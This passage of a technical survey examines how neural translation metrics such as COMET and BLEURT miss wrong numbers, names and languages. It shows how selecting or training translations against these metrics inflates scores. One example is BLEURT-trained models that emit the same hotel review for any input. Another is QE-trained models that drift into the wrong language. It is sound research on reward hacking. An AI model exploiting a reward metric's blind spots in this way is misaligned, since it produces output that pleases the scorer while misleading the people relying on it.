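With the largest deduction, the average penalty for a wrong number rose more than tenfold and exceeded the penalty for a noun. The metric still matched human rankings of translation systems about as well as before. But the translations it selected improved much less than one would expect from the penalties. The number score rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. On numbers, the new version beat chrF++ but not BLEU into English, and it trailed both into German. Its name score into German rose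 from 54.2 to 60.5, still below BLEU's 62.5.

Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, since even a human reference scores only about 93 on numbers. The artificial errors also covered only one kind of mistake, replacing one number with another, whereas a sampled translation can drop a number altogether. When Amrhein and Sennrich raised the share of artificial errors above 10% of the training data, the gain in sensitivity shrank, probably because the data then contained fewer correct numbers for comparison.

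As an unwelcome side effect, the largest deduction reduced the penalty for copying the source by roughly half when translating into English and by about 40% when translating into German (last column of the table). A copy usually keeps every number and name intact, so training a metric to reward matching numbers may also reduce its penalty for copies.

### Where the information gets lost

Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, learns very similar vectors for different numbers and for different rare names during pretraining, and that fine-tuning might not be able to separate them. They cite evidence that pretrained language models are bad at filling in numbers, such as how many legs a bird has. They also suggest that human raters may have overlooked wrong numbers, in which case COMET would have learned from its training data to overlook them too.

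A test on Greek gives some reason to doubt that the encoder is the main obstacle. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, compared CometKiwi with LaBSE and four other sentence encoders, which score a translation by how close its vector is to the source's. None of the five was trained on translation ratings. The table shows how often each method scored a correct Greek translation above a copy with one error, and how much CometKiwi deducted for the error on average.

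| Error | Encoders, correctly ranked | CometKiwi, correctly ranked | CometKiwi, average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 90.0–95.3% | 99.3% | 0.1051 |
| Name | 93.3–99.3% | 98.7% | 0.1130 |
| Number | 96.7–99.3% | 89.3% | 0.0148 |
| Date or time | 93.3–100% | 72.0% | 0.0027 |

All five encoders beat CometKiwi on both numbers and dates. One of them, Jina Embeddings v3, uses a version of XLM-RoBERTa and ranked 96.7% of the number pairs correctly. An encoder of this type can therefore learn to tell numbers apart, which makes the training objective or the ratings a more likely cause of CometKiwi's number errors. The result doesn't show what the encoder could distinguish straight after pretraining, because its developers had trained it further to match texts by meaning.

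CometKiwi also penalizes name errors about eight times as heavily as number errors, so the two don't always go together as they did in COMET-20. A wrong date barely lowers the score. With only 75 examples, the exact accuracy for dates is uncertain, but a policy trained on CometKiwi would have very little incentive to get dates right.

Another possible cause is that COMET encodes the texts separately and compares only their averages. *The Inside Story* (2023) used methods that trace a metric's score back to individual words, and found that they located serious errors less well in COMET than in UniTE, which encodes the texts together. Access to the source made a particular difference to UniTE for wrong numbers.

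Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, tried to restore the lost detail. They marked each word piece of the translation according to whether it matched the reference, and gave COMET these marks as extra input. On DEMETR, $\tau$ rose from 0.875 to 0.924. Training COMET on data with 40% artificial number and name errors gave 0.873, no better than the original. Most of DEMETR's 35 kinds of error don't involve numbers or names, so this average could hide an improvement on those two. The marks require a reference, so they can't help a QE metric. In MBR decoding, they would come from comparing with other samples, which may contain the same mistakes.

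### Newer metrics

Later tests of numbers, names and negation mostly use errors inserted on purpose. Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, introduced SMAUG, a tool that makes such errors look natural. To change a name or a number, it hides the original and uses a language model to fill the gap, then discards results that fail automatic checks. For negation, it rewrites a verb and uses a second model to confirm that the new sentence contradicts the old one.

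Their test set has about 50 checked examples per kind of error and language pair. The metrics entered at WMT in 2022, including COMET-22 and an early MetricX, did much better than COMET-20, but numbers remained the hardest category for those that use a reference. QE metrics did better than reference-based ones on all five kinds of error, probably because the flawed candidate was a near copy of the reference, as in many ACES pairs. Alves and colleagues also found that the metrics that ranked translations most accurately tended to deduct the most for errors, with a correlation of 0.89. A metric's ranking accuracy is therefore some guide to the overall size of its penalties, though it can mislead about a single kind of error.

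xCOMET has made the most visible progress. In a test with SMAUG, Guerreiro and colleagues found that a negation error, a wrong number or a wrong name lowered its score by a median of about 20 points out of 100. COMET-20 deducted only about 3% as much for a wrong number as for an unrelated sentence. If xCOMET's penalties are as large on a system's own samples, far fewer wrong numbers should survive selection. But *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) still lists COMET among the standard metrics that impose only a nominal penalty for a wrong number, so developers who keep using older versions keep the problem.

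Names may remain a weakness for recent metrics when the reference is wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) damaged the references but not the translations for 705 English texts, each translated into German, Chinese and Korean. At the lightest level of damage, typically one swapped name, xCOMET-XXL scored the translation higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one in 38% of cases, and MetricX-24-XXL did so in 30%. A metric that ignored names would do so about half the time. When the damage reversed a statement, the rates were only 7% and 4%. In MBR decoding, where samples serve as references, a name that many samples get wrong could therefore survive even with a recent metric, while reversed statements should be easier to catch.

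The figures for names need confirmation, because chrF scores rose by 43 points on average after the swaps, far more than a few changed names should cause. Kim and colleagues also tried taking the lower of the scores from xCOMET and its QE counterpart. This cut xCOMET's failures from 38% to 21%, mostly by ignoring the reference. They cite earlier evidence that language models used as judges also rely too much on the reference and make little use of the source. Replacing the metric with such a judge may therefore not solve the problem.

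Combining several metrics is a simpler remedy, since BLEU and COMET miss different errors. In Glushkova and colleagues' experiments, a weighted average of BLEU, chrF and COMET ranked 96.9% of DEMETR's critical errors correctly, compared with 95.8% for COMET alone. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found that human raters rated translations selected by a group of metrics higher than those selected by a single one. Researchers would have to repeat the original count on translations selected by such a group, or by xCOMET alone, to find out whether either removes more wrong numbers than COMET-20 did.

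## Human ratings of translations that metrics selected

Counting wrong numbers and names shows how selecting translations with COMET affects those errors, but not whether the translations get better overall, since a metric might remove more errors than it lets through. People have to rate the selected translations to determine that.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, collected such ratings in an experiment that varied only the way of choosing a translation:

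1. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro translated each source 128 times by random sampling, and once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.
2. Up to 17 metrics each chose one of the 128 samples. Reference-based metrics used MBR decoding and QE metrics used reranking.
3. Raters marked errors under MQM for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. Scores ran from 0 to 25.
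4. The same rater scored every translation of a given segment, so a strict rater could not put one method at a disadvantage.

For Chinese to English and English to German, raters scored the translations selected by all five metrics: MetricX, its QE version, xCOMET, CometKiwi and COMET-22. For the other four language pairs, they scored only those selected by MetricX and its QE version.

Selection looked clearly successful by most neural metrics. Across 14 language pairs, choosing translations with MetricX raised the average xCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 85.5 and the average CometKiwi-XXL score from 76.8 to 79.0, compared with greedy decoding. Neither metric was used in the selection. Two other neural scores fell slightly, COMET-22 from 85.2 to 84.9 and BLEURT from 77.3 to 76.6. The overlap scores fell much further, with chrF dropping from 57.2 to 50.3.

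Human raters did not generally score translations selected by a single metric above those from greedy decoding, and in four cases they scored them significantly lower. These were MetricX for Chinese to English, MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam, and two metrics built for particular regions, AfriCOMET-QE for Swahili and IndicCOMET for Malayalam. Other neural metrics had scored the same translations significantly above greedy decoding.

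### More fluent, less accurate

According to Kovacs and colleagues, selecting translations with a single metric generally improved fluency in the high-resource languages but reduced accuracy in most language pairs. The table gives average MQM points by type of text for the two high-resource pairs. The ensemble in the last column combines several metrics.

| Text | Accuracy errors: greedy | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | All errors: greedy | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | Ensemble |
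|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.65 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.52 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 2.32 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 1.77 | 2.44 | 3.65 | 3.59 | 3.37 | 5.43 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.03 | 3.21 | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
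| Chinese–English reviews | 1.23 | 2.36 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.38 | 2.19 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.28 | 1.58 |

Selecting translations with either metric increased accuracy errors in six of the seven kinds of text. Few of the differences within a single row are statistically significant, and accuracy errors clearly fell in German reviews, so the pattern across rows is more informative than any one figure. The fluency gains were also inconsistent. Selecting with MetricX reduced fluency errors in only three of the seven kinds of text.

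These ratings fit the prediction that a metric that penalizes wrong meaning too lightly will select fluent but inaccurate translations. But "accuracy" in MQM covers mistranslations, omissions and additions, so the averages don't show which of the known blind spots led to the errors.

### The seller who said "not yet"

One case shows how a bad choice can happen. In a Chinese review, a customer phones a shop to ask whether an order has shipped. The next sentence means roughly "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." Greedy decoding translated it as "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." The rater deducted one point for fluency and none for accuracy.

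MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the sellers say that "they don't have it in stock yet" but can ship it that afternoon. The rater deducted 10 points for accuracy. These are the metrics' scores for three of the translations, this time against a human reference:

| Translation | Human MQM | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
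| Greedy: "not yet" | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| "don't have it in stock yet" | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| "it was not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

xCOMET gave the wrong translation a perfect score. It also gave every other translation that Kovacs and colleagues list for this sentence at least 0.997, so the ranking depended on differences in the third decimal place. MetricX put the wrong translation ahead of an error-free one by 0.005 on a 25-point scale. Neither metric needed a strong bias toward invented details to make this choice. It was enough that they deducted almost nothing for one.

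Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding is part of the problem. The version of MetricX they used compares a translation only with the other samples, not with the source, so a fluent mistake that many samples share can score highest. This can't be the whole explanation, because xCOMET, which does use the source, selected the same sentence. Missing context probably contributed too. The metrics scored the sentence without the customer's question, and "not yet" on its own could refer to stock as easily as to shipping.

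The human scores are also somewhat noisy. The rater deducted nothing for "it was not ready yet" but 5 points for another translation with "it is not yet ready". Each translation had only one rater, so there is no way to check how often this happened.

### Averaging the ranks

COMET-22 and CometKiwi scored the out-of-stock translation well below the greedy one, so using several metrics together could have prevented the mistake. Kovacs and colleagues combined them by rank. Each metric $m$ in a set $M$ orders the 128 samples from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the method keeps the sample with the lowest average rank $r_m$:

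$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y_i} \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} r_m(y_i).$$

The best ensemble included the metrics whose licenses allow commercial use, among them MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF and BLEU, but not xCOMET or CometKiwi. Over all six language pairs, its translations were significantly better than those from greedy decoding, and it was the best method in every pair except English to Hindi. For the Chinese review, it selected a translation that keeps "not yet" and has no accuracy errors. However, it was not better everywhere, as the two news rows in the first table show.

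Kovacs and colleagues think the ensemble works because each metric overrates different bad translations. Averaging ranks also limits the influence of any one metric, because however extreme its score is, it can't contribute a rank better than 0. If one of ten metrics ranks a bad translation first (0) and the other nine rank it at 60, its average is 54, and it loses to a translation that all ten rank at 20.

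Ranks have a drawback too, because they discard the size of the differences between scores. When scores are as close together as xCOMET's were for the seller's reply, a difference of 0.001 can move a sample many places. An ensemble also doesn't protect against a flaw that most of its members share, which is a concern for ensembles of chat reward models as well.

### Why earlier studies favored a single metric

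Earlier human evaluations, including some by Freitag, had found that MBR decoding with one neural metric beat greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues consider several reasons for the conflict with these findings. They found no clear effect of text type. They also doubt that another metric would have done much better, because only one of the metrics they hadn't tested with raters, xCOMET-XL, agreed with the human scores more closely than MetricX and xCOMET-XXL did.

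Their preferred explanation is that translation systems have improved. Raters scored professional translations above the systems' output in the earlier studies, but in this one greedy decoding beat the professional references in all six language pairs. If a system's output is often awkward, a metric that recognizes fluent text can find better samples. Once nearly all the samples are fluent, there is little fluency left to gain, and the metric's errors about meaning determine more of its selections. This explanation is plausible and fits the ratings, but nobody has tested it by running the same metrics on an old and a new system.

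Two 2026 studies confirm that metrics have trouble choosing among recent translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took about 200 English paragraphs, drew eight random translations of each from the WMT 2025 systems, and checked which translation each metric ranked first. The QE metrics ranked the translation with the highest human score first in 11% to 18% of cases, for both Chinese and Russian. Guessing would pick that translation about 12.5% of the time.

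Language models did better when they compared the translations two at a time. Wu and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first position, and added up the wins. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found the best translation in about 36% of cases for Russian and 18% to 22% for Chinese. The eight translations came from different systems, some of which may have used these metrics in development, so the metrics might do better on samples from a single untuned system.

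*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on more of the WMT 2025 data. MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL each ordered only 56% to 58% of pairs the same way as the human raters. When the pool included broken translations, the three metrics agreed closely with one another, mainly because they all detected the broken ones. Agreement among several metrics may therefore come from the easy cases.

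### Metric interference

If selection raises the scores of other neural metrics without improving the translations, a held-out metric is a weaker check than it seems. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference, which occurs whenever developers evaluate a system with a metric that influenced its output, or with a related one.

They sampled 20 translations of each source from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized in translation, and selected among them by MBR decoding. For English to Chinese, selecting with COMET-22 raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. To see where the averages came from, Pombal and colleagues then compared the two metrics sentence by sentence:

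- When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one and used no metric, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences.
- When they kept the small model and selected with COMET, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of sentences and disagreed for about 33%, mostly with COMET rising and chrF falling.

So a minority of sentences accounts for the disagreement between the averages. Even where chrF did not change, selection raised COMET by almost two points on average. Without interference, when two systems differ by that much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

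A fall in chrF does not prove that a translation got worse, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer characters with the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at human scores from WMT 2024. They compared a Tower system that used COMET for MBR decoding, and separately GPT-4, with four systems that had not used COMET. For Tower, the gains in COMET were again larger than the gains in human scores justified.

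Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less than selecting with COMET itself. The two metrics have similar architectures and were trained on similar human ratings, and their scores for single sentences correlate at 0.75. Some of that correlation reflects real quality and some reflects shared mistakes, so COMET is more likely than average to overrate a translation that BLEURT overrates.

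Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern. When Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores fell. These translations had no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the judge or the metrics were more accurate.

Using a metric to choose training data caused much less distortion. Pombal and colleagues trained small Gemma models on 80,000 sentence pairs selected by different QE metrics from a pool of 10 million. The model trained on a metric's selections still scored highest on that metric. But the filtered data was better than a random sample according to nearly all metrics, and filtering with CometKiwi raised chrF as well as COMET. The pool consisted of existing translations, so the metric could not steer the model's own output toward its blind spots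 sentence by sentence.

### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. For a system that used COMET, it works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output, such as Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a regression model (a random forest) to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
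4. Score the optimized system with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

If selection raised COMET by three points, but the other metrics rose only as much as they usually do when COMET rises by one point, the prediction removes most of the excess.

MINTADJUST was only slightly more accurate than uncorrected COMET. On WMT 2024 data, Pombal and colleagues measured soft pairwise accuracy in comparisons between Tower and every other system. MINTADJUST reached 0.8278 and COMET 0.8277. When they compared Tower with only the strongest systems, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.685 and 0.678. A version of MINTADJUST that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866 over all comparisons, but they found this setting by trying many on the same test data.

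The baselines MetricX and xCOMET, the obvious held-out choices, scored 0.822 and 0.820, slightly below COMET, even though COMET had guided the selection. The correction relies on these metrics, whose own scores are also somewhat inflated. It can only help with evaluation, because a policy trained to raise the corrected score would learn to exploit the other metrics, since the score depends only on them.

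### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The same gap appears among competing systems. Pombal and colleagues report that at WMT 2024, the Tower system ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. Tower is documented to have used COMET to select its translations.

The contrast between automatic and human rankings was sharper a year later. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, placed first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human ratings, winning in 14 language pairs, but it came eighth in the automatic ranking for English to Egyptian Arabic.

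That ranking averaged three trained metrics and two language models prompted as judges. The separate scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* show that the two kinds of scorer disagreed:

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
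| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 5.7 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, but both judges scored Gemini higher. Neither judge is a Google model, so a preference for their own output doesn't explain their scores. But judges may not stay independent for long, because some participants had already used the same judging prompt as a reward.

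The rankings alone can't establish that Shy-hunyuan-MT exploited the metrics. Developers had optimized some models for the metrics in the ranking, but the organizers don't name those models. The two systems also differ in size and training data, among other things. A gap between them could mean that the metrics overrate one, underrate the other, or both. The metrics scored whole paragraphs, although researchers have mostly tested them on sentences. Recognition errors in the speech transcripts may also have lowered the scores of systems that translated the speech correctly.

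The choice of systems for human rating also adds bias. In 2025, the organizers used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate, usually 18 per language pair. Raters might therefore never see a system that the metrics had underrated, though they could expose one that the metrics had overrated. For 2026, WMT dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have people rate all systems except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026).

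One entry in the 2026 round comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document, and used QE metrics to choose one. Their first version averaged the ranks from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. Nine were correct Indonesian that the program had mistaken for Malay, but the rest were real failures. For English to Belarusian, 63 of 198 choices were in Ukrainian or Russian, and for English to Kazakh, 54 of 198 were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian.

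This failure was predictable from the challenge sets, but here it occurred without anyone planting an error. Averaging ranks did not prevent it because both metrics have the same blind spot. Choosing among the top three candidates with COMET still left 87 flagged documents, since several candidates in the same wrong language can raise one another's scores. Kanojia and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting a penalty whenever the program detected the wrong language. This lowered MetricX scores only slightly, because the wrong-language translations had beaten the best correct ones by a small margin.

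They entered the repaired version in the competition, where human raters scored it. The entry did as well as the strongest systems where the metric had selected a translation by one of the leading commercial models, but fell up to 17 points behind on the 100-point ESA scale where the metric had not. The pool included translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the metric had probably rejected better candidates. However, the comparison was not controlled, because people did not rate the rejected candidates.

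## Training smaller systems against BLEURT and COMET-QE

Training can turn a rare bad translation into the usual one, whereas selecting among samples can only bring out bad translations that a system already produces. Two experiments on systems much smaller than today's showed how large this effect can be. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on one metric at a time, mostly with human references. In a later experiment, He and colleagues trained on QE metrics, without references.

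### One metric at a time

Yan and colleagues built small models to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. After ordinary training on parallel text, they fine-tuned each model by minimum risk training, using beam search to find 12 candidate translations per source. Each run used a single metric as its reward, and they kept the saved version of the model that scored highest on that metric.

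One of the metrics, BARTScore, scores a translation by the probability that the language model BART assigns to it given the source or the reference, or to the reference given the translation. BARTScore is not trained on human ratings.

The table shows the English-to-German runs. Each row gives the percentage change in every metric from the start of fine-tuning to the chosen checkpoint. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

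| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.0 |
| BARTScore | −100 | −176.8 | +92.2 | −79.8 | −574.4 | −385.8 |
| BLEURT | −100 | −107.5 | −20.3 | +15.0 | −435.0 | −408.7 |
| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +9.9 |
| UniTE | −39.1 | −15.3 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −4.3 | +21.7 |

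Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15%, but BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative. Training on BARTScore was just as destructive. Training on COMET didn't cause a collapse, although BLEU fell by 15%. COMET and UniTE mostly rose together, but both start from XLM-RoBERTa, so their agreement is weak evidence that the translations improved.

### Hotel reviews for any source

The BLEURT-trained model produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 English test sentences. For another 386, its output differed from that text only in the capitalization of one letter. The text is a clumsy hotel review that praises the location and the staff twice. It contains the nonsense word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful".

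BLEURT gave this review a score of 0.87 when the reference was "123", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." In He and colleagues' tests, the best English-to-German system at WMT 2022 averaged 0.78 on the same version of BLEURT. Yan and colleagues call this extreme case of over-rewarded output a universal translation, because it scores highly whatever the reference.

The collapse depended on the language pair:

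| BLEURT as reward | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Training steps to highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435.0% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | 250 |

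The two ruined models had by far the largest gains in BLEURT, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have considered them the most successful. Because checkpoints were chosen by reward, the collapsed versions were kept.

In a parallel case, *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite texts so that translation systems handle them badly. Late in training, the model reuses the same high-reward constructions for many inputs, so the paper selects an earlier checkpoint that balances difficulty with readability and diversity.

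With BARTScore as the reward, BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions. When translating from German to English, the model most often produced "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

### Corpus bias and metric design

Yan and colleagues attribute BLEURT's failure to biased training data. The English-German corpus contains many hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily learn to produce one. BLEURT learned partly from artificial examples, and Yan and colleagues suggest that text from translation corpora also taught it to score such sentences too highly.

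The corpus explains why the model wrote about hotels, but it can't be the only cause of the collapse. The German-to-English model learned from the same sentence pairs and didn't collapse when trained on BLEURT, while the English-to-Chinese model learned from a different corpus and did. BLEURT therefore seems easier to exploit in German and Chinese than in English, perhaps because it learned from more English examples. Retraining either the metric or the translation model without the hotel reviews would test the corpus explanation directly, but nobody has done this.

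It is also unclear how the model came to produce the hotel review. Early in training, the 12 candidates for an unrelated sentence are unlikely to have included a complete hotel review. But the training data contained real hotel reviews, for which phrases about friendly staff were correct. The model may have been rewarded for those phrases there and then started using them elsewhere, because it uses the same parameters for every sentence.

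For BARTScore, Yan and colleagues blame the metric's design. A metric based on a language model's probabilities tends to give high scores to text that is easy to generate, and after a few repetitions of "Mallorca!" the next one is easy to predict. UvA-MT, another likelihood-based metric, also gave high scores to unreadable output, which supports this explanation.

A variant of BARTScore measures only how well the translation predicts the reference, so it doesn't penalize surplus text as long as the translation itself is there. Yan and colleagues found that training on this variant could produce universal suffixes, which a model can attach to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

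### Why earlier tests missed universal translations

Neither ACES nor DEMETR, the two large challenge sets from 2022, contained universal translations. DEMETR did include ordinary unrelated sentences, empty text and shuffled text. Karpinska and colleagues reported that BLEURT-20 and BARTScore both ranked the real translation higher in all of these cases.

For BLEURT, this result was too narrow rather than wrong. Every translation in DEMETR is in English, and BLEURT's training runs for translation into English didn't collapse. The main study of natural hallucinations also used translations into English. A developer who took BLEURT's good results as evidence about German output was relying on tests that contained only English output.

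BARTScore is a clearer failure of prediction because its runs collapsed in English too. Testing a metric on random unrelated sentences shows how it scores typical unrelated text. Even a perfect result on a thousand such sentences is weak evidence of how high the best-scoring unrelated text would score, and training searches for that text. To find a universal translation in advance, a tester would have to search for a single text that scores well against many references.

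The one faint warning about BARTScore was its accuracy on DEMETR's minor errors, which was the lowest of the neural metrics at 79.5%. These errors include repeated words, but also misspellings and missing punctuation, so few readers would have predicted an output that consisted of nothing but "Mallorca!".

These collapses also contradict a prediction that the hallucination studies seemed to support, that text fully detached from the source would lose reward and become rarer. The prediction may hold for detached text that a translation system happens to produce, but not for text that training has shaped to score well on the metric.

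### Keeping the model close to the words

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies. One mixes the metric-based loss with the ordinary translation loss, which penalizes the model for assigning low probability to the words of the human reference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

The first term comes from minimum risk training and the second is the ordinary loss. For English to German with BLEURT as the reward, the best results came at $\lambda = 0.4$ and $0.6$. BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level, while the metrics trained on human ratings rose. Stopping the original run before it collapsed gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

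The other remedy combines two metrics into one reward. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT prevented the collapse. With BLEURT and COMET together, COMET and UniTE rose by about 14.5%, slightly more than COMET rose when it was the only reward. A metric with a serious flaw can still be useful in a combination, because a hotel review that raises BLEURT slightly also lowers COMET a lot.

To check for repeated outputs, Yan and colleagues computed the entropy of the translations of the test set,

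$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of test sentences that received translation $i$. If all 3,003 translations are different, $H$ is 11.55. The model trained on BLEURT alone reached only 6.58, which is what about 96 equally common translations would give. Both combinations restored it to 11.55, so the hotel reviews were gone. The measure would not notice a universal suffix, however, since each translation would still be different.

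Yan et al. acknowledge that their method detects a flaw only when the other metrics don't share it. He et al. ran into this problem with COMET.

### Quality estimation as the reward

He and colleagues used Reward ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the best-scoring of its own samples. They tried 12 settings, combining three QE metrics, two starting models and two groups of languages:

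- The metrics were COMET-QE-DA, COMET-QE-MQM and UniTE-MUP, which they used without a reference.
- The starting models were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a multilingual translation model.
- The high-resource group paired English with German and Chinese. The low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech.

He et al. trained each model on all four translation directions in its group at once, for 10 rounds with LLaMA and 20 with NLLB. They evaluated the results with BLEURT and COMET-22, neither of which they used as a reward.

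In many runs the reward kept rising after BLEURT had begun to fall. One Chinese source shows what COMET-QE-DA rewarded:

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five pieces of advice about drinking responsibly | 5.60 |
| A German version of the heading | 4.58 |

The correct translation had the lowest score. The added advice is fluent and on topic, but none of it is in the source. The German version roughly keeps the meaning, though the user asked for English. Both errors were easy for the model to produce because LLaMA had learned to continue text and the system also translated into German.

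He and colleagues tracked the share of outputs with an unusual length or the wrong language. Both errors stayed rare through the early and middle stages of training, then surged. RAFT can produce such a surge through compounding, without any late change in the metric. Suppose that one sample in 10,000 is in the wrong language and that the metric always scores such samples highest. If the model learns to reproduce the best-of-eight selections exactly, the error rate rises over five rounds from 0.01% to 0.08%, 0.6%, 5%, 34% and 96%. After two rounds, a developer who read 100 outputs would have about an even chance of seeing no errors.

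### When COMET missed the failure

The worst results came from NLLB on the low-resource languages. The next table gives average BLEURT scores for all 12 settings. Each pair of scores is for plain RAFT, then RAFT+, which adds penalties.

| Starting model | Languages | Before RAFT | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7, 70.3 | 70.5, 70.9 | 69.4, 70.1 |
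| NLLB | high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7, 63.1 | 68.9, 69.4 | 61.0, 60.5 |
| LLaMA | low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6, 69.5 | 61.5, 64.8 | 68.6, 69.0 |
| NLLB | low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4, 65.9 | 51.9, 65.6 | 39.4, 65.8 |

Plain RAFT improved BLEURT in eight of the 12 settings, so QE metrics were often useful rewards even without protection. But with COMET-QE-DA, the low-resource NLLB model's BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, while its average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6. He and colleagues inspected the translations and found severe off-target errors.

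Comparing each direction's scores before training and after plain RAFT with COMET-QE-DA shows where the rise in COMET came from.

| Direction | BLEURT | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 → 72.5 | 83.1 → 85.2 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 → 33.2 | 71.1 → 64.7 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 → 29.7 | 73.2 → 70.5 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 → 30.1 | 57.3 → 73.8 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

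COMET fell slightly in two of the three failed directions, but a 16.5-point gain in Czech-to-Ukrainian translation more than offset these losses in the average. The character-overlap metric chrF, which many researchers consider outdated, fell sharply in all three failed directions.

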